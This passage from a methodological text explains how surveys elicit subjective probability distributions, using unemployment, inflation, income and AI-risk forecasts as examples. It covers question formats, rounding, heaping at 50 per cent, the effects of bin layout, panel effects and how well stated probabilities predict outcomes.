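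Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 401 members of the American public, along with economists and other specialists, to forecast the unemployment rate in 2030 and 2050. They defined the rate and showed a graph of its history, which gave everyone the same facts but probably pulled some answers towards recent values. The rate is undefined if no human has a job or is looking for one, so they told anyone who expected this by then to enter 0 per cent and explain why. The question needed a rule for that case, but this one makes a forecast of a world without human workers look in the data like a forecast of full employment.

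### The chance of falling below a threshold

The income questions that Dominitz and Manski asked give values of the cumulative distribution, which is the chance that a quantity will be lower than any chosen value. Respondent A puts the chance of an unemployment rate below 4 per cent at 10 per cent, below 6 per cent at 50 per cent, below 8 per cent at 75 per cent and below 12 per cent at 90 per cent. Subtracting each chance from the next recovers her points: 40 between 4 and 6, 25 between 6 and 8, and 15 between 8 and 12.

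Choosing the thresholds is difficult because a household on $20,000 needs different ones from a household on $120,000. Interviewers therefore first asked for the lowest and then the highest amount that total household income could possibly be over the next twelve months, before taxes. A computer used the midpoint of the two answers to pick four neighbouring thresholds from a list of fifteen that ran from $5,000 to $150,000. The interviewer then asked for the percent chance, or "CHANCES OUT OF 100", that the household's income would be below each threshold, starting with the smallest.

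Dominitz and Manski used the lowest and highest figures to choose thresholds for the later questions, not as literal limits on a person's income. Four answers reveal most about a person's beliefs when the thresholds span the incomes that he or she considers possible. They also worried about anchoring, people's tendency to adjust their beliefs towards any figure an interviewer mentions. If an interviewer begins by asking someone who expects an income of at least $30,000 about the chance of an income below $15,000, that person may decide that such a low income is plausible and give it a higher chance than before.

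Not every respondent gave a usable distribution. Of the 622 people in the survey, 509 answered the questions about the lowest and highest income, and 489 of those went on to give chances. Dominitz and Manski then dropped 52 who had given the same chance at all four income thresholds, which left 437. Of those 52, 22 had answered 100 per cent at all four and 15 had answered 0 per cent. These 37 may not have been confused, since someone sure of an income outside the thresholds would have answered the same way. In all, 70 per cent of the sample gave a usable forecast of next year's household income, whereas only 63 per cent reported their actual income for the past year.

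### Points in bins

In a bin question, the respondent divides the probability among ranges, as respondent A did above. The New York Fed introduces its inflation question with the words "In your view, what would you say is the percent chance that", then lists ten ranges with a box beside each. The ranges run from inflation of 12 per cent or higher to deflation (falling prices) of 12 per cent or more. The two end ranges have no outer limit, and the others are 2 percentage points wide near zero and 4 points wide further out. The survey shows a running total as people type.

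In one of the bank's two trials, 96 per cent of respondents put points in more than one range, and the average respondent used 4.8 ranges. In the other, 89 per cent did so, and the average was 3.8.

Potter and colleagues prefer bins to thresholds partly because filling in bins makes some contradictions impossible. With threshold questions, for example, a person can give a 30 per cent chance of inflation below 2 per cent but only a 20 per cent chance of inflation below 4 per cent, even though any inflation below 2 per cent is also below 4.

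But bins can also steer people. A respondent who knows nothing about inflation can see that the designers thought it worth separating 0 to 2 percent from 2 to 4 percent, and lumped everything above 12 percent together. Potter and colleagues admit that nobody fully knows how much the results depend on the number, width and position of the bins.

An early comparison suggests that the way a survey asks for a distribution could have a large effect on the answers. In 1989 the Bank of Italy asked households how fast their earnings would grow, using twelve ranges, several of them only one percentage point wide. Dominitz and Manski compared the results with those of their own American survey by dividing each person's standard deviation, a measure of spread, by his or her mean. This ratio was 0.025 or less for 88 per cent of the Italians but only 20 per cent of the Americans. Although Dominitz and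 Manski were tempted to conclude that Americans feel far more uncertain about their incomes, they thought the two surveys too different for a precise comparison. The Italians had filled in narrow ranges for earnings growth, while the Americans had answered threshold questions about total household income.

### Fixing the chance and asking for the figure

In a quantile question, the researcher sets the probability and the respondent gives the matching value. Duke University, for example, asks finance executives at American firms about the stock market's return over the next year. They first complete a sentence saying there is "a 1-in-10 chance the actual return will be less than" some percentage. They then give the return they expect, and finally the return they see a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding.

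Karger and colleagues used the same approach for unemployment, asking for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Respondent A would answer 4, 6 and 12 per cent. She sees a 1-in-10 chance of a rate below 4, even odds of a rate above or below 6, and a 1-in-10 chance of a rate above 12.

Asking for percentiles takes only three answers, and the researcher need not suggest any figures. There is no top bin, so a person who fears 40 per cent unemployment can say so. But percentiles are hard to explain. Dominitz and Manski tried such questions in their pretests and gave them up because telephone interviewers could not show people a picture. They had more success with high school students, who gave the medians of their future incomes on a computer.

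The choice of format can greatly affect the results. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked, among other things, when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They called this milestone "high-level machine intelligence". A random half of the respondents got threshold questions, in which they gave the chance of reaching a milestone within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half got quantile questions, in which they gave the number of years until the chance reached 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The threshold group's forecast put a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the quantile group's put it 17 years away.

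Two earlier surveys in the series had found a gap in the same direction. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. Anchoring might explain part of the difference. A researcher who sees 50 years on the list may infer that 50 years is a reasonable timescale. Everyone got much the same dates, whereas Dominitz and Manski fitted the thresholds to each person. But quantile questions can also give a hint, because asking for the year in which the chance will reach 90 per cent implies that it will get that high. If changing the format can halve the forecast of specialists who work with numbers, a pollster who asks the public about AI timelines would do well to split the sample between both versions.

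### Beans, balls and boxes

Percentages are abstract, so some surveyors use beans or stones instead. The interviewer lays out a box for each range, hands the respondent ten or twenty beans or stones, and asks the respondent to put more of them in the boxes for more likely ranges. With 20 beans, each stands for 5 per cent, and respondent A would put 2, 8, 5, 3 and 2 in her five boxes. Potter and colleagues note that researchers have put probability questions, with suitable instructions and visual aids, to Indian fishermen and farmers, Mexican teenagers, poor families in the Colombian countryside and Tongans who hoped to emigrate.

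The economists Adeline Delavande, Xavier Giné and David McKenzie tested the procedure on boat owners in India, who forecast the value of their catch. They randomly varied the number of beans. Some people got preset ranges, and others got ranges based on their own lowest and highest figures. The answers changed little, though more beans and a larger number of preset ranges made the forecasts somewhat more accurate.

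Delavande and Susann Rohwedder, another economist, moved the objects on to a screen and asked older Americans to place 20 balls in seven bins to show what they expected to receive from Social Security, the state pension. A randomly chosen group answered percent-chance questions instead, and about a fifth of those answers contradicted each other and could not be used. Almost everyone who got the balls gave a usable answer. But a person with 20 balls cannot express any chance between zero and 5 per cent, so the method is too coarse for a question about human extinction.

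### Points for outcomes without a scale

People can divide 100 points among outcomes described in words, even for something nobody can measure on a scale, such as how well the arrival of very capable AI turns out. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and to assign probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity, "with probabilities adding to 100%". AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, gave a rapid increase in human flourishing as an example of an "extremely good" outcome and human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" one. The three outcomes in between were good on balance, roughly neutral and bad on balance.

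A question asking only whether good or bad outcomes were more likely would have shown that 68 per cent of the researchers leaned towards good. The points respondents assigned to each outcome also show that 48 per cent of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, and that 64 per cent of all respondents gave some chance to both extremes.

The outcomes in such a list have an order but no distances between them, so a researcher cannot calculate a mean or a variance. The researcher can instead treat each outcome as a separate yes-or-no event and measure uncertainty about it with p(1 − p), as before. If each person's points add up to 100, the group's averages do too, but its medians may not. Suppose three people divide their points among good, neutral and bad outcomes as 80, 20 and 0; 20, 80 and 0; and 0, 20 and 80. The medians are 20, 20 and 0, which add up to 40,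 and the median of 0 for the bad outcome does not reflect the 80 points that one person gave it. In the AI researchers' survey, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent.

A percentage that people assign to an outcome is not always a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what share of the panel would eventually say that a given scenario best described AI in 2030. The institute's report first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. A reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the panel, that nobody had asked the experts for probabilities, and the institute changed the report. On average, the experts expected 23 per cent of the panel to pick the "rapid" scenario. An expert might give that answer because she is unsure how fast AI will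 progress, or because she is quite sure but expects her colleagues to disagree about which scenario fits.

### Time, and catching mistakes

The time needed depends mostly on the number of answers. For one distribution, a respondent gives three answers with quantile questions, up to six with threshold questions (including the lowest and highest figures), five with the AI researchers' list of outcomes, and up to ten with the New York Fed's boxes. Respondents need the introduction and the practice question only once, however many topics follow.

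The New York Fed's monthly questions, including a supplement on a changing topic, take about fifteen minutes. In its trials, people rated the bin questions only slightly harder than questions that asked for a single forecast. The survey of AI researchers also took about fifteen minutes, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and on average 96 per cent of those who saw a question answered it. The public would probably be a little less patient, because the researchers were specialists and AI Impacts paid them. AI Impacts kept the survey short by showing most questions to a random 5 to 50 per cent of respondents.

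Surveys can catch some mistakes while people are still answering. If a respondent's entries in the New York Fed's ten boxes do not add up to 100, the respondent sees the message "Please change the numbers in the table so they add up to 100." Only about 1 per cent of people in the trials ended with the wrong total. In Dominitz and Manski's telephone survey, interviewers told people whenever they gave a smaller chance for a higher threshold than for a lower one. For quantile questions, software can flag inconsistent answers, such as a 10th percentile above the 50th.

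These prompts produce answers that add up to 100%, but a respondent who is 20 points short can add the missing points to any box, so a correct total doesn't show that the answers reflect the respondent's beliefs. Corrections also hide how many people had difficulty at first, unless the survey keeps the original answers, which would be easy to store.

Another check is to ask for a single best guess as well and compare it with the distribution. The New York Fed does this, with the two questions in random order, and the guesses in its trials closely tracked the means and medians of people's distributions. A mismatch is not always a mistake. Respondent A might give 5 per cent as her best guess because 4 to 6 is her likeliest range, 6 because that is her median, or about 7 because that is her average. The economists Joseph Engelberg, Charles Manski and Jared Williams compared professional forecasters'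 best guesses with the same people's distributions and found that the guesses tended to be more optimistic about the economy when the two differed.

### From a few answers to a curve

A few answers do not determine a whole distribution. Respondent A put 40 points between 4 and 6 per cent, but did not say how many of them belong below 5 per cent. Researchers fill such gaps by assuming that each person's distribution has a particular mathematical shape and finding the version that best fits the answers.

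Dominitz and Manski assumed a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right-hand tail and no values below zero. For each respondent, they chose the median and interquartile range that minimized the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the four stated chances.

Fitting a curve fails when three or more of the four answers are 0 or 100 per cent, because the best-fitting curve then shrinks to a single point. Suppose someone gives a 0, 0, 80 and 100 per cent chance of an income below $30,000, $35,000, $40,000 and $50,000. She has put an 80 per cent chance on an income between $35,000 and $40,000 and a 20 per cent chance on one between $40,000 and $50,000, but the fitted curve puts all the probability on $40,000. The curves of 85 of the 437 respondents shrank to a point, so some people with a fitted range of zero were less certain than their curves suggest.

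The New York Fed uses a method that Engelberg, Manski and Williams developed for professional forecasters. If a person puts points in three or more bins, the method fits a generalised beta distribution. Two of the four numbers that define this curve set where it starts and ends, and the other two set its shape, so it can be narrow or wide and lean to either side. One or two bins give too little information to determine four numbers, so the method uses a simpler shape. Manski describes it as an isosceles triangle in both cases, while Potter and colleagues describe a flat distribution for one bin and a triangle for two.

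Respondent B is much surer about unemployment than respondent A. He puts 20 points on a rate of 4 to 6 per cent and 80 on 6 to 8. His triangle covers all of the fuller bin and reaches just far enough into the other for a fifth of its area to lie below 6. If it extends x points below 6, its base is x + 2 points long, and the share of its area below 6 is

2 × (x ÷ (x + 2))².

Setting this equal to 0.2 gives x = 0.92, so the triangle runs from about 5.1 to 8, with its peak at about 6.5. The method therefore gives a rate of 4.5 per cent zero probability, though B never ruled it out.

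Both the beta curve and the triangle are meant for beliefs with a single peak. That did little harm in the inflation trials, where fewer than 2 per cent of people left an empty bin between two filled ones. Questions about AI may well produce more such answers. Someone who thinks that AI will either have little effect or take a large share of jobs could put 60 points on an unemployment rate of 4 to 6 per cent, 40 on 12 to 20 and none in between. A curve with one peak would spread some of her probability over 6 to 12 per cent, which she considers impossible.

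### Bins without an upper limit

Surveys usually leave the last bin open, so the researcher has to assume where it ends. Respondent A put 10 points in a top bin that stops at 20 per cent. If the questionnaire had labelled that bin "12 per cent or higher", she would have put the same 10 points there. The table shows how her results would change if the researcher placed all the points in each bin at its midpoint.

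| Assumed end of the top bin | Midpoint of the top bin | A's mean | A's variance | A's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 16 | 7.15 | 12.6 | 6 |
| 30 per cent | 21 | 7.65 | 23.7 | 6 |
| 50 per cent | 31 | 8.65 | 59.4 | 6 |

The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is almost five times larger in the last row than in the first, although A's answers are identical. Her median does not change, and neither does her interquartile range, which runs from 4.75 to 8 if the points are spread evenly within each bin. Medians and interquartile ranges are therefore safer summaries when people put points in an open bin, but only because they ignore how bad the worst outcomes could be, which may be what a researcher surveying beliefs about AI risk most wants to know.

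Fitting a generalised beta distribution does not remove the problem, because A's answers do not show how her last 10 points are spread above 12 per cent, and the curve's end point is an estimate based mainly on her other answers. It would be better to ask her one extra question about the highest rate she thinks possible, like the one Dominitz and Manski used to choose thresholds. Her answer would set the bin's upper limit.

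### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

With the top bin closed at 20 per cent, the midpoints give respondent A a mean of

0.10 × 3 + 0.40 × 5 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.10 × 16 = 7.15 per cent.

Her median is 6 per cent, because exactly 50 of her points lie below that rate. Her variance is 12.63. Respondent B's mean is 0.20 × 5 + 0.80 × 7 = 6.6 per cent and his variance is 0.64. His median is 6.75 per cent if his points are spread evenly within each bin.

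It is therefore unclear which of them is more pessimistic about jobs. A's forecast has the higher mean rate, but B's has the higher median. A also gives a 25 per cent chance to a rate above 8 per cent, which B rules out.

The same figures make it possible to measure how much of the spread in a group's forecasts is within-person uncertainty and how much is disagreement. Imagine picking one person at random, and then picking one outcome at random according to that person's probabilities. The outcome's distance from the group's mean has two parts, the distance from the outcome to the person's own mean and the distance from that mean to the group's. Squaring the sum of the two and averaging over all the picks gives

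total variance = average within-person variance + variance of the means.

Squaring also produces a term containing the product of the two distances, but this term averages to zero because the distances of each person's possible outcomes from that person's own mean average to zero. For a yes-or-no event, the formula reduces to the one for the towns in the first section.

For A and B, the average within-person variance is (12.63 + 0.64) ÷ 2 = 6.63. The group mean is 6.875, and each person's mean is 0.275 away from it, so the variance of the means is 0.275², or 0.08. The total is 6.71, and almost 99 per cent of it is uncertainty, nearly all of it A's. A poll that asked only for average forecasts would report 7.15 and 6.6 per cent, and readers would think that A and B agree and are both fairly confident.

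Readers can easily mistake the spread of people's best guesses for their uncertainty. In Manski's example, the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve both publish a chart that shows inflation between 1 and 3 per cent in some future year. The Bank of England's chart means that its committee collectively sees no chance of inflation outside that range. The Federal Reserve's chart means that every member's best guess fell within the range, and doesn't show how unsure each member was. Manski complains that economists have made this mistake with forecasters' best guesses for decades.

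The split works only for variances. Interquartile ranges do not add up this way, so the New York Fed measures uncertainty as the median of people's interquartile ranges and disagreement as the interquartile range of their means.

Karger and colleagues analysed the forecasts they collected using a more detailed version of the variance formula that also separates scenarios for AI progress. With the scenarios combined, about 85 per cent of the variance in the public's forecasts of unemployment in 2030 came from uncertainty within each person, and 15 per cent came from disagreement between people's central forecasts. For 2050, disagreement accounted for 31 per cent of the variance.

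These shares depend on the curves too. The calculation left out a third of the public's forecasts for 2030, compared with about a tenth of the economists'. Karger and colleagues also fitted normal distributions, which are symmetrical, but Respondent A's upper figure of 12 per cent is three times as far from her median of 6 as her lower figure of 4. A normal curve centred on 6 would understate the probability she gives to unemployment above 12 per cent, or overstate the probability she gives to unemployment below 4 per cent.

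## How far stated probabilities can be trusted

The calculations so far take people's numbers at face value. But people round, guess, take hints from the questionnaire and sometimes write 50 when they have no idea. Researchers have measured each of these habits, mostly in surveys about money, health and prices, and have at least a partial remedy for each.

### Fifty per cent and "fifty-fifty"

The most obvious fault is heaping, where answers bunch on a few round numbers, above all 50. The share of people who say 50 depends heavily on the subject. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, by the economists Pamela Giustinelli, Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari, counts the answers that older Americans gave in the Health and Retirement Study between 2002 and 2014. The table shows seven of the questions, each with at least 8,600 responses.

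| Chance that … | Said 50 | Said 0 or 100 | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the stock market will be higher in a year | 33.5% | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| mutual funds will be worth more in a year | 24.7% | 9.3% | 15.7% |
| the US will have an economic depression within ten years | 23.4% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| I will live to 75 or more | 21.9% | 20.4% | 3.8% |
| mutual funds will beat the cost of living by 8% over ten years | 16.2% | 7.6% | 30.7% |
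| I will lose my job in the next year | 12.9% | 40.5% | 1.7% |
| I will receive an inheritance within ten years | 4.3% | 75.5% | 3.2% |

People seldom answer 50 percent when asked about their chance of receiving an inheritance, presumably because they know whether they have a wealthy relative. They give that answer far more often to questions about the economy. It may be a good answer to whether shares will rise, but almost a quarter of the answers about a depression were also 50 percent, and of the seven questions, that one is probably the most similar to a question about an AI disaster.

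Some of these 50s apparently stand for the phrase "fifty-fifty", in the sense of "I have no idea", rather than for a probability of 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies on fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, for which several surveys had found suspiciously many 50s. The excess appeared when people could give any number and disappeared when they had a scale with explicit options.

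Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether each number was a good estimate or whether they did not know. People who answered 50 were more likely than others to say they did not know, especially if they had little education or were poor with numbers. The probabilities followed by a "don't know" were also worse data, because they were less closely related to the respondent's age, illnesses and visits to specialists.

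Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, found a way to detect empty answers without a follow-up question. He used three waves of the Survey of Economic Expectations from 1999 to 2001, in which interviewers asked about $1,000 invested in a mutual fund. As with Dominitz and Manski's income questions, the lowest and highest amounts a person thought possible determined the thresholds they were asked about. Someone who answered $600 and $1,100 was first asked for the chance that the investment would be worth more than $500. This person thinks its value will hardly fall below $600, so the answer should be close to 100 per cent, and 50 makes no sense. By this kind of test, at least 65 per cent of the 50s conveyed no information.

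A follow-up question can help identify people who answer 50 per cent because they are unsure. In 2008, interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study asked people who gave a 50 per cent chance of mutual funds rising whether they thought a rise and a fall were about equally likely or whether they were just unsure. Researchers then left out those who were unsure. But 50s made up at most 70 per cent of the answers that Gouret identified as empty. Most of the others were multiples of 5 and 10, which a pollster who followed up only the 50s would miss. It therefore seems better to ask everyone a follow-up question, or at least a random part of the sample. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) instead examines how analysts might redistribute the surplus 50s over the rest of the scale.

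The way analysts treat answers of 50 per cent can change the reported mean. Suppose 30 out of 100 people give a 50 per cent chance that AI will cause some defined disaster by 2040, and the other 70 give 10 per cent on average. The mean is 22 per cent. A follow-up then finds that 20 of the 30 had no idea. Without them, the mean falls to 15 per cent. If the analyst keeps them but allows that their beliefs could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, the mean lies between 12 and 32 per cent. Each figure is defensible as long as the pollster explains how it was calculated.

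### Rounding

Sceptics warned Manski that people would answer only 0, 50 or 100. In each wave of the Health and Retirement Study, only 4 to 6 per cent of the 16,000 to 20,000 respondents gave one of those three answers to every question they answered. Another 10 to 14 per cent used a number from 1 to 4 or from 96 to 99 at least once but did not use finer numbers elsewhere on the scale.

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari pooled the seven waves, which gave them an average of 107 answers per person, enough to study individual habits. About half the respondents rounded more finely below 25 and above 75 than in between, and only about 5 per cent did the opposite. This is encouraging for questions about dangers, where the difference between 2 and 7 matters more than the difference between 52 and 57. But finer rounding mostly means using multiples of 5 instead of 10. Only 1.1 per cent of answers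 about the chance of a depression were numbers such as 2 or 98, which lie below 25 or above 75 and are not multiples of 5. Whole percentages also cannot express a chance of one in ten thousand.

The remedy for rounding is to treat each answer as an interval. In 2010, Manski and Molinari proposed inferring how a person rounds from all their answers together, and a later paper refined the rule. For example, if someone answers four questions about personal finances with 5, 30, 60 and 85 percent, the answers near the ends are multiples of 5 and those in the middle are multiples of 10. The analyst therefore assumes that the person rounds to the nearest 5 near the ends and to the nearest 10 in the middle. The 5 then stands for anything from 2.5 to 7.5 percent, and the 30 for anything from 25 to 35 percent.

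Without such intervals, analysts can misread differences between people. Suppose two people who round to the nearest 25 put their chance of living to 75 at 37 and 38 per cent. They will report 25 and 50, making a trivial difference look large. Two others, at 40 and 60 per cent, will both report 50 and appear to agree. Pollsters can't tell how a respondent rounds from a single percent-chance question on AI. Adding four or five others, for example on rain or the respondent's job, would give them some evidence.

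### People who have a range in mind

Rounding and heaping are ways of misreporting an exact number that a person has in mind, but some people have no such number. Someone asked about the chance that AI will cause a disaster might honestly answer "somewhere between 1 and 40 per cent" and be unable to narrow the range.

This imprecision differs from the within-person uncertainty in the earlier sections. Someone who gives a fair coin exactly a 50 per cent chance of landing heads is as uncertain as possible about the outcome but precise about the probability, while someone who says "between 1 and 40" is also vague about the probability. A percent-chance question requires a single figure, so the second person may well choose 20, which looks the same as a 20 from someone with a precise estimate.

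Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari suggest letting people choose whether to answer with a number or a range. They later tried this in the Health and Retirement Study with questions about dementia and long-term care. Nearly half the respondents had imprecise probabilities, and almost a third of those with precise ones had rounded them. Most older people have seen dementia in someone they know, so imprecise probabilities are probably at least as common for AI risk, which is less familiar.

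Analysts can easily average ranges, though the result is itself a range, which newspaper editors will like less than a single figure. If half a sample says exactly 10 per cent and the other half says 0 to 40 per cent, the mean lies between 5 and 25 per cent.

### Where the bins are

When respondents divide points among bins, the layout of the bins can affect their answers more than their knowledge of the subject does. In *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023) recruited 1,301 Americans in December 2021, when inflation was about 7 per cent, and randomly assigned them to 13 versions of the New York Fed's inflation question, about 100 people to each. With the standard bins, which are centred on zero, the average forecast was 5.6 per cent. It fell to −0.3 per cent when the researchers moved every boundary down by 12 points, and rose to 8.2 per cent when they moved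 every boundary up by 12. Doubling the width of the bins roughly doubled the average within-person uncertainty, from 3.1 to 6.1 points.

With only 100 people per version, the smaller differences are uncertain, but a swing of more than eight points is too large to be due to chance. A central bank that wants to know whether the public expects 2 per cent inflation has a serious problem if the answer depends on where it sets the boundaries between answer ranges.

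Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024), in *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, compared two ways of asking the same people about inflation, using several thousand American households in November 2020. In one format, respondents divided points among the New York Fed's ten bins. In the other, they named a low, a medium and a high inflation rate of their own and divided 100 points among the three. The average chance they gave to falling prices was 33.5 per cent with the bins and 1.3 per cent with their own scenarios. Almost 30 per cent of people put points in all ten bins, including the one for prices falling by 12 per cent or more in a year. Many of them apparently thought that every bin should get some points.

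The formats agreed better on unemployment, which matters more for AI. The ranges people considered possible overlapped by 59 per cent on average, against 35 per cent for inflation. Even so, 30 per cent of respondents put points in all seven unemployment bins, including the one for rates above 20 per cent. If a pollster adds a bin for "more than 50 per cent unemployment" to a question about AI, some people will therefore probably put points in it, and the pollster should be cautious about reporting this as a public fear.

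Letting people choose their own values also has drawbacks. About a quarter of respondents in effect gave a single inflation rate instead of three. Others gave extreme rates, so the raw average of the scenario forecasts was 11.6 per cent. It fell to 4.1 per cent only when Boctor and colleagues used a method that gives outliers less weight.

One remedy is to build the question around each person's own range and ask only for comparisons. Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann (2025), in *A choice-based approach to the measurement of inflation expectations*, call theirs the midpoint method. Respondent A from the last section, who spread her 100 points over unemployment rates from 2 to 20 per cent, shows how it works:

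- She gives 2 and 20 per cent as the lowest and highest rates she considers possible. The halfway point is 11, so the software asks whether a rate of 2 to 11 or of 11 to 20 is more likely. She picks the lower range.
- The software halves the lower range and asks her to choose between 2 to 6.5 and 6.5 to 20. She has about 56 points below 6.5, so she again picks the lower.
- The next choice is between 2 to 4.25 and 4.25 to 20, and this time she picks the upper.
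- The new halfway point, between 4.25 and 6.5, is about 5.4. It is less than 1.5 points from the last one, so the software stops and records 5.4 as her median.

The median from her own points is 6, so three easy choices have come within about 0.6 of a point of it. The software then divides each half in the same way to find her quartiles, and she never has to state a probability.

Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues compared the midpoint method with bins among 811 people in Britain in September 2023 and 4,018 in the United States in November 2024. In the United States, the bins group gave falling prices a 17 per cent chance, and the midpoint group gave 4 per cent. They then showed people the probability of falling prices implied by their own answers, without telling them where it came from. In the midpoint group, 56 per cent thought it was about right. In the bins group, 46 per cent thought so,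 and 42 per cent thought it should be lower.

The average within-person uncertainty in the British survey was 1.5 points with the midpoint method and 3.8 with the standard bins, so an estimate of public uncertainty means little unless the question format is reported with it. The lower figure is not necessarily the right one. In a separate experiment, participants drew numbers from a known distribution and then reported their beliefs. The midpoint method came closer to the true mean and spread, but it understated the chance of a negative number, whereas the bins greatly overstated it. Questions about AI may be asked mainly to measure the chance of unlikely extremes, and a method that understates that chance is not obviously safer than one that overstates it. If a pollster has to use bins, it is sensible to try two layouts on random halves of the sample and publish both results.

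### Numeracy and missing answers

All these errors are more common among some people than others. In the Health and Retirement Study, respondents with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests rounded less. In the comparison by Boctor and colleagues, people with higher incomes or a college education gave more similar answers in the two formats. Women's answers differed more between formats than men's, and the researchers could not say why.

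If more people in one group say 50 because they have no idea, the groups' averages can differ even when the people with a view agree. Suppose the graduates and non-graduates who have thought about an AI disaster both give it a 10 per cent chance on average. If 10 per cent of graduates and 30 per cent of non-graduates have no idea and say 50, the averages will be 14 and 22 per cent. A reporter might wrongly conclude that less educated people are more afraid of AI.

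Outright refusal is a smaller problem. Between 1 and 2.5 per cent of respondents in each wave of the Health and Retirement Study answered none of the probability questions. But non-response varies greatly with the subject, as the table above shows. Fewer than 2 per cent of workers failed to give a chance of losing their job, while 31 per cent of respondents gave no answer on whether mutual funds would beat the cost of living by 8 per cent. If 31 per cent of a sample is missing, the average for the whole sample could lie anywhere in a range 31 points wide, because the missing people could all have said 0 or all have said 100. That is an extreme assumption, but people who skip a question about share prices are surely not a random selection.

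A pollster can reduce the problem by including a practice question and showing a scale. A couple of arithmetic questions would also let the pollster report results separately for people who are comfortable with numbers. Excluding less numerate people would make the data tidier, but the sample would no longer represent the whole public.

### Asking the same people again

Taking part in a survey panel changes people's answers. In *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, Kim and Binder compared people's later answers to the New York Fed's monthly survey with their own first ones, allowing for changes in the economy. By the twelfth interview, people's inflation forecasts were 2.6 percentage points lower than at their first, and their uncertainty was 34 per cent lower. Nearly half of the fall in the forecasts, 1.2 points, came straight after the first interview.

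Kim and Binder's explanation is that people start to notice inflation in the news after answering a question about it. Respondents' forecasts also became more accurate. People who were very uncertain at the start changed most, and better educated and richer people changed less, presumably because they already knew more. The effect was smaller for respondents' expectations about their own earnings, which people think about without prompting.

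In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, new panel members expected average inflation of 11.5 per cent, while those who had taken part before expected 2.4 per cent. Taking part repeatedly could also change the answers of a panel asked about AI every month. Its members might start reading articles about AI that they used to skip, and after a year they might be too well informed to represent the general public. Nobody can say in advance whether this would make them more or less worried.

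Panel effects are weaker for most attitude questions. Kim and Binder cite a study of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of opinions, in which only about 12 per cent of the selected questions showed clear panel effects. Where the effects do occur, the remedy is a steady supply of new members. The New York Fed adds about 150 each month to a sample of about 1,300, and analysts can look at the newcomers separately. *What's happening with inflation expectations* (2025), a commentary on a University of Texas website, advises using only each person's first wave. That discards almost nine tenths of the data and makes the margin of error about three times as large. For a rare subject like AI, it may be less wasteful to repeat the questions only once or twice a year, since panel effects seem to be smaller when more time passes between interviews.

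### What the answers predict

With so many faults, stated probabilities could in principle be uninformative. Researchers can test this by comparing them with what people later do or experience.

The best known test of stated probabilities is by the economists Michael Hurd and Kathleen McGarry, who used the first waves of the Health and Retirement Study. In 1992, the study's members estimated their chances of living to 75 and to 85. Those still alive at the next interview had given chances about 50 per cent higher than those who had died. People also lowered their estimates when they developed a new illness.

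Todd Elder, another economist, got less favorable results from a longer follow-up. Using 15 years of the same study, he found that ordinary life tables, which give death rates for the whole population by age, predicted deaths much better than people's own estimates did. The estimates also failed to reflect how quickly the risk of dying rises with age. So the answers give some information about who is healthier but are a rather poor guide to how likely anyone is to die. Manski mentions a worse case, in which American teenagers gave highly inaccurate and sometimes contradictory answers about their chance of dying within the next year or several years.

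Estimates of job loss follow the same pattern. Dickerson and Green found that German workers overestimated the risk, but those who gave higher numbers did lose their jobs more often. In the Health and Retirement Study, Melvin Stephens found that workers' stated chances helped to predict later job losses even after he allowed for their other characteristics. Manski and Michael Straub had no data on later job losses, but the 3,561 answers they studied, from 1994 to early 1998, fitted what economists know about the labour market. Expected job loss fell with schooling, and black workers' estimates of their own risk were nearly double white workers', close to the ratio of the two groups' unemployment rates at the time, which was slightly more than two.

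Researchers have tested whether people act on their stated inflation expectations. Olivier Armantier and co-authors at the New York Fed asked people what inflation they expected, then had them choose, for real money, between an investment whose payoff depended on inflation and one that paid a fixed sum. Respondents received no bonus for a correct forecast. Their choices were correlated with their stated expectations, and most chose in ways that fitted economic theory. Those whose choices did not fit the theory tended to have less education and weaker number skills.

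The question format matters here as well. In their American survey, Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues gave random groups different facts about professional inflation forecasts, which shifted people's own forecasts. They then asked about plans to buy durable goods. When they measured expectations with the midpoint method, higher expected inflation went with more planned buying in all three categories, as theory predicts. With bins, the effects were often too small to distinguish from chance and were not all in the same direction.

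Some evidence also suggests that the uncertainty within one person's answer is real. In *Expectations*, the economist David Rothschild describes an interactive graphic on which ordinary people drew whole probability distributions. Those who drew narrower distributions made more accurate forecasts, which would not happen if the width were just noise.

The studies suggest that stated probabilities are better for ranking people than for measuring the size of a risk. A pollster who removed the answers of people with no idea could reasonably use the rest to say that one group thinks an AI disaster more likely than another. Reporting that the public puts the chance at exactly 12 per cent would be much riskier. Even the evidence for ranking comes from events such as redundancy and illness, about which people know things that a statistician does not, whereas hardly anyone has private information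 about AI.

### Election polls in percentages

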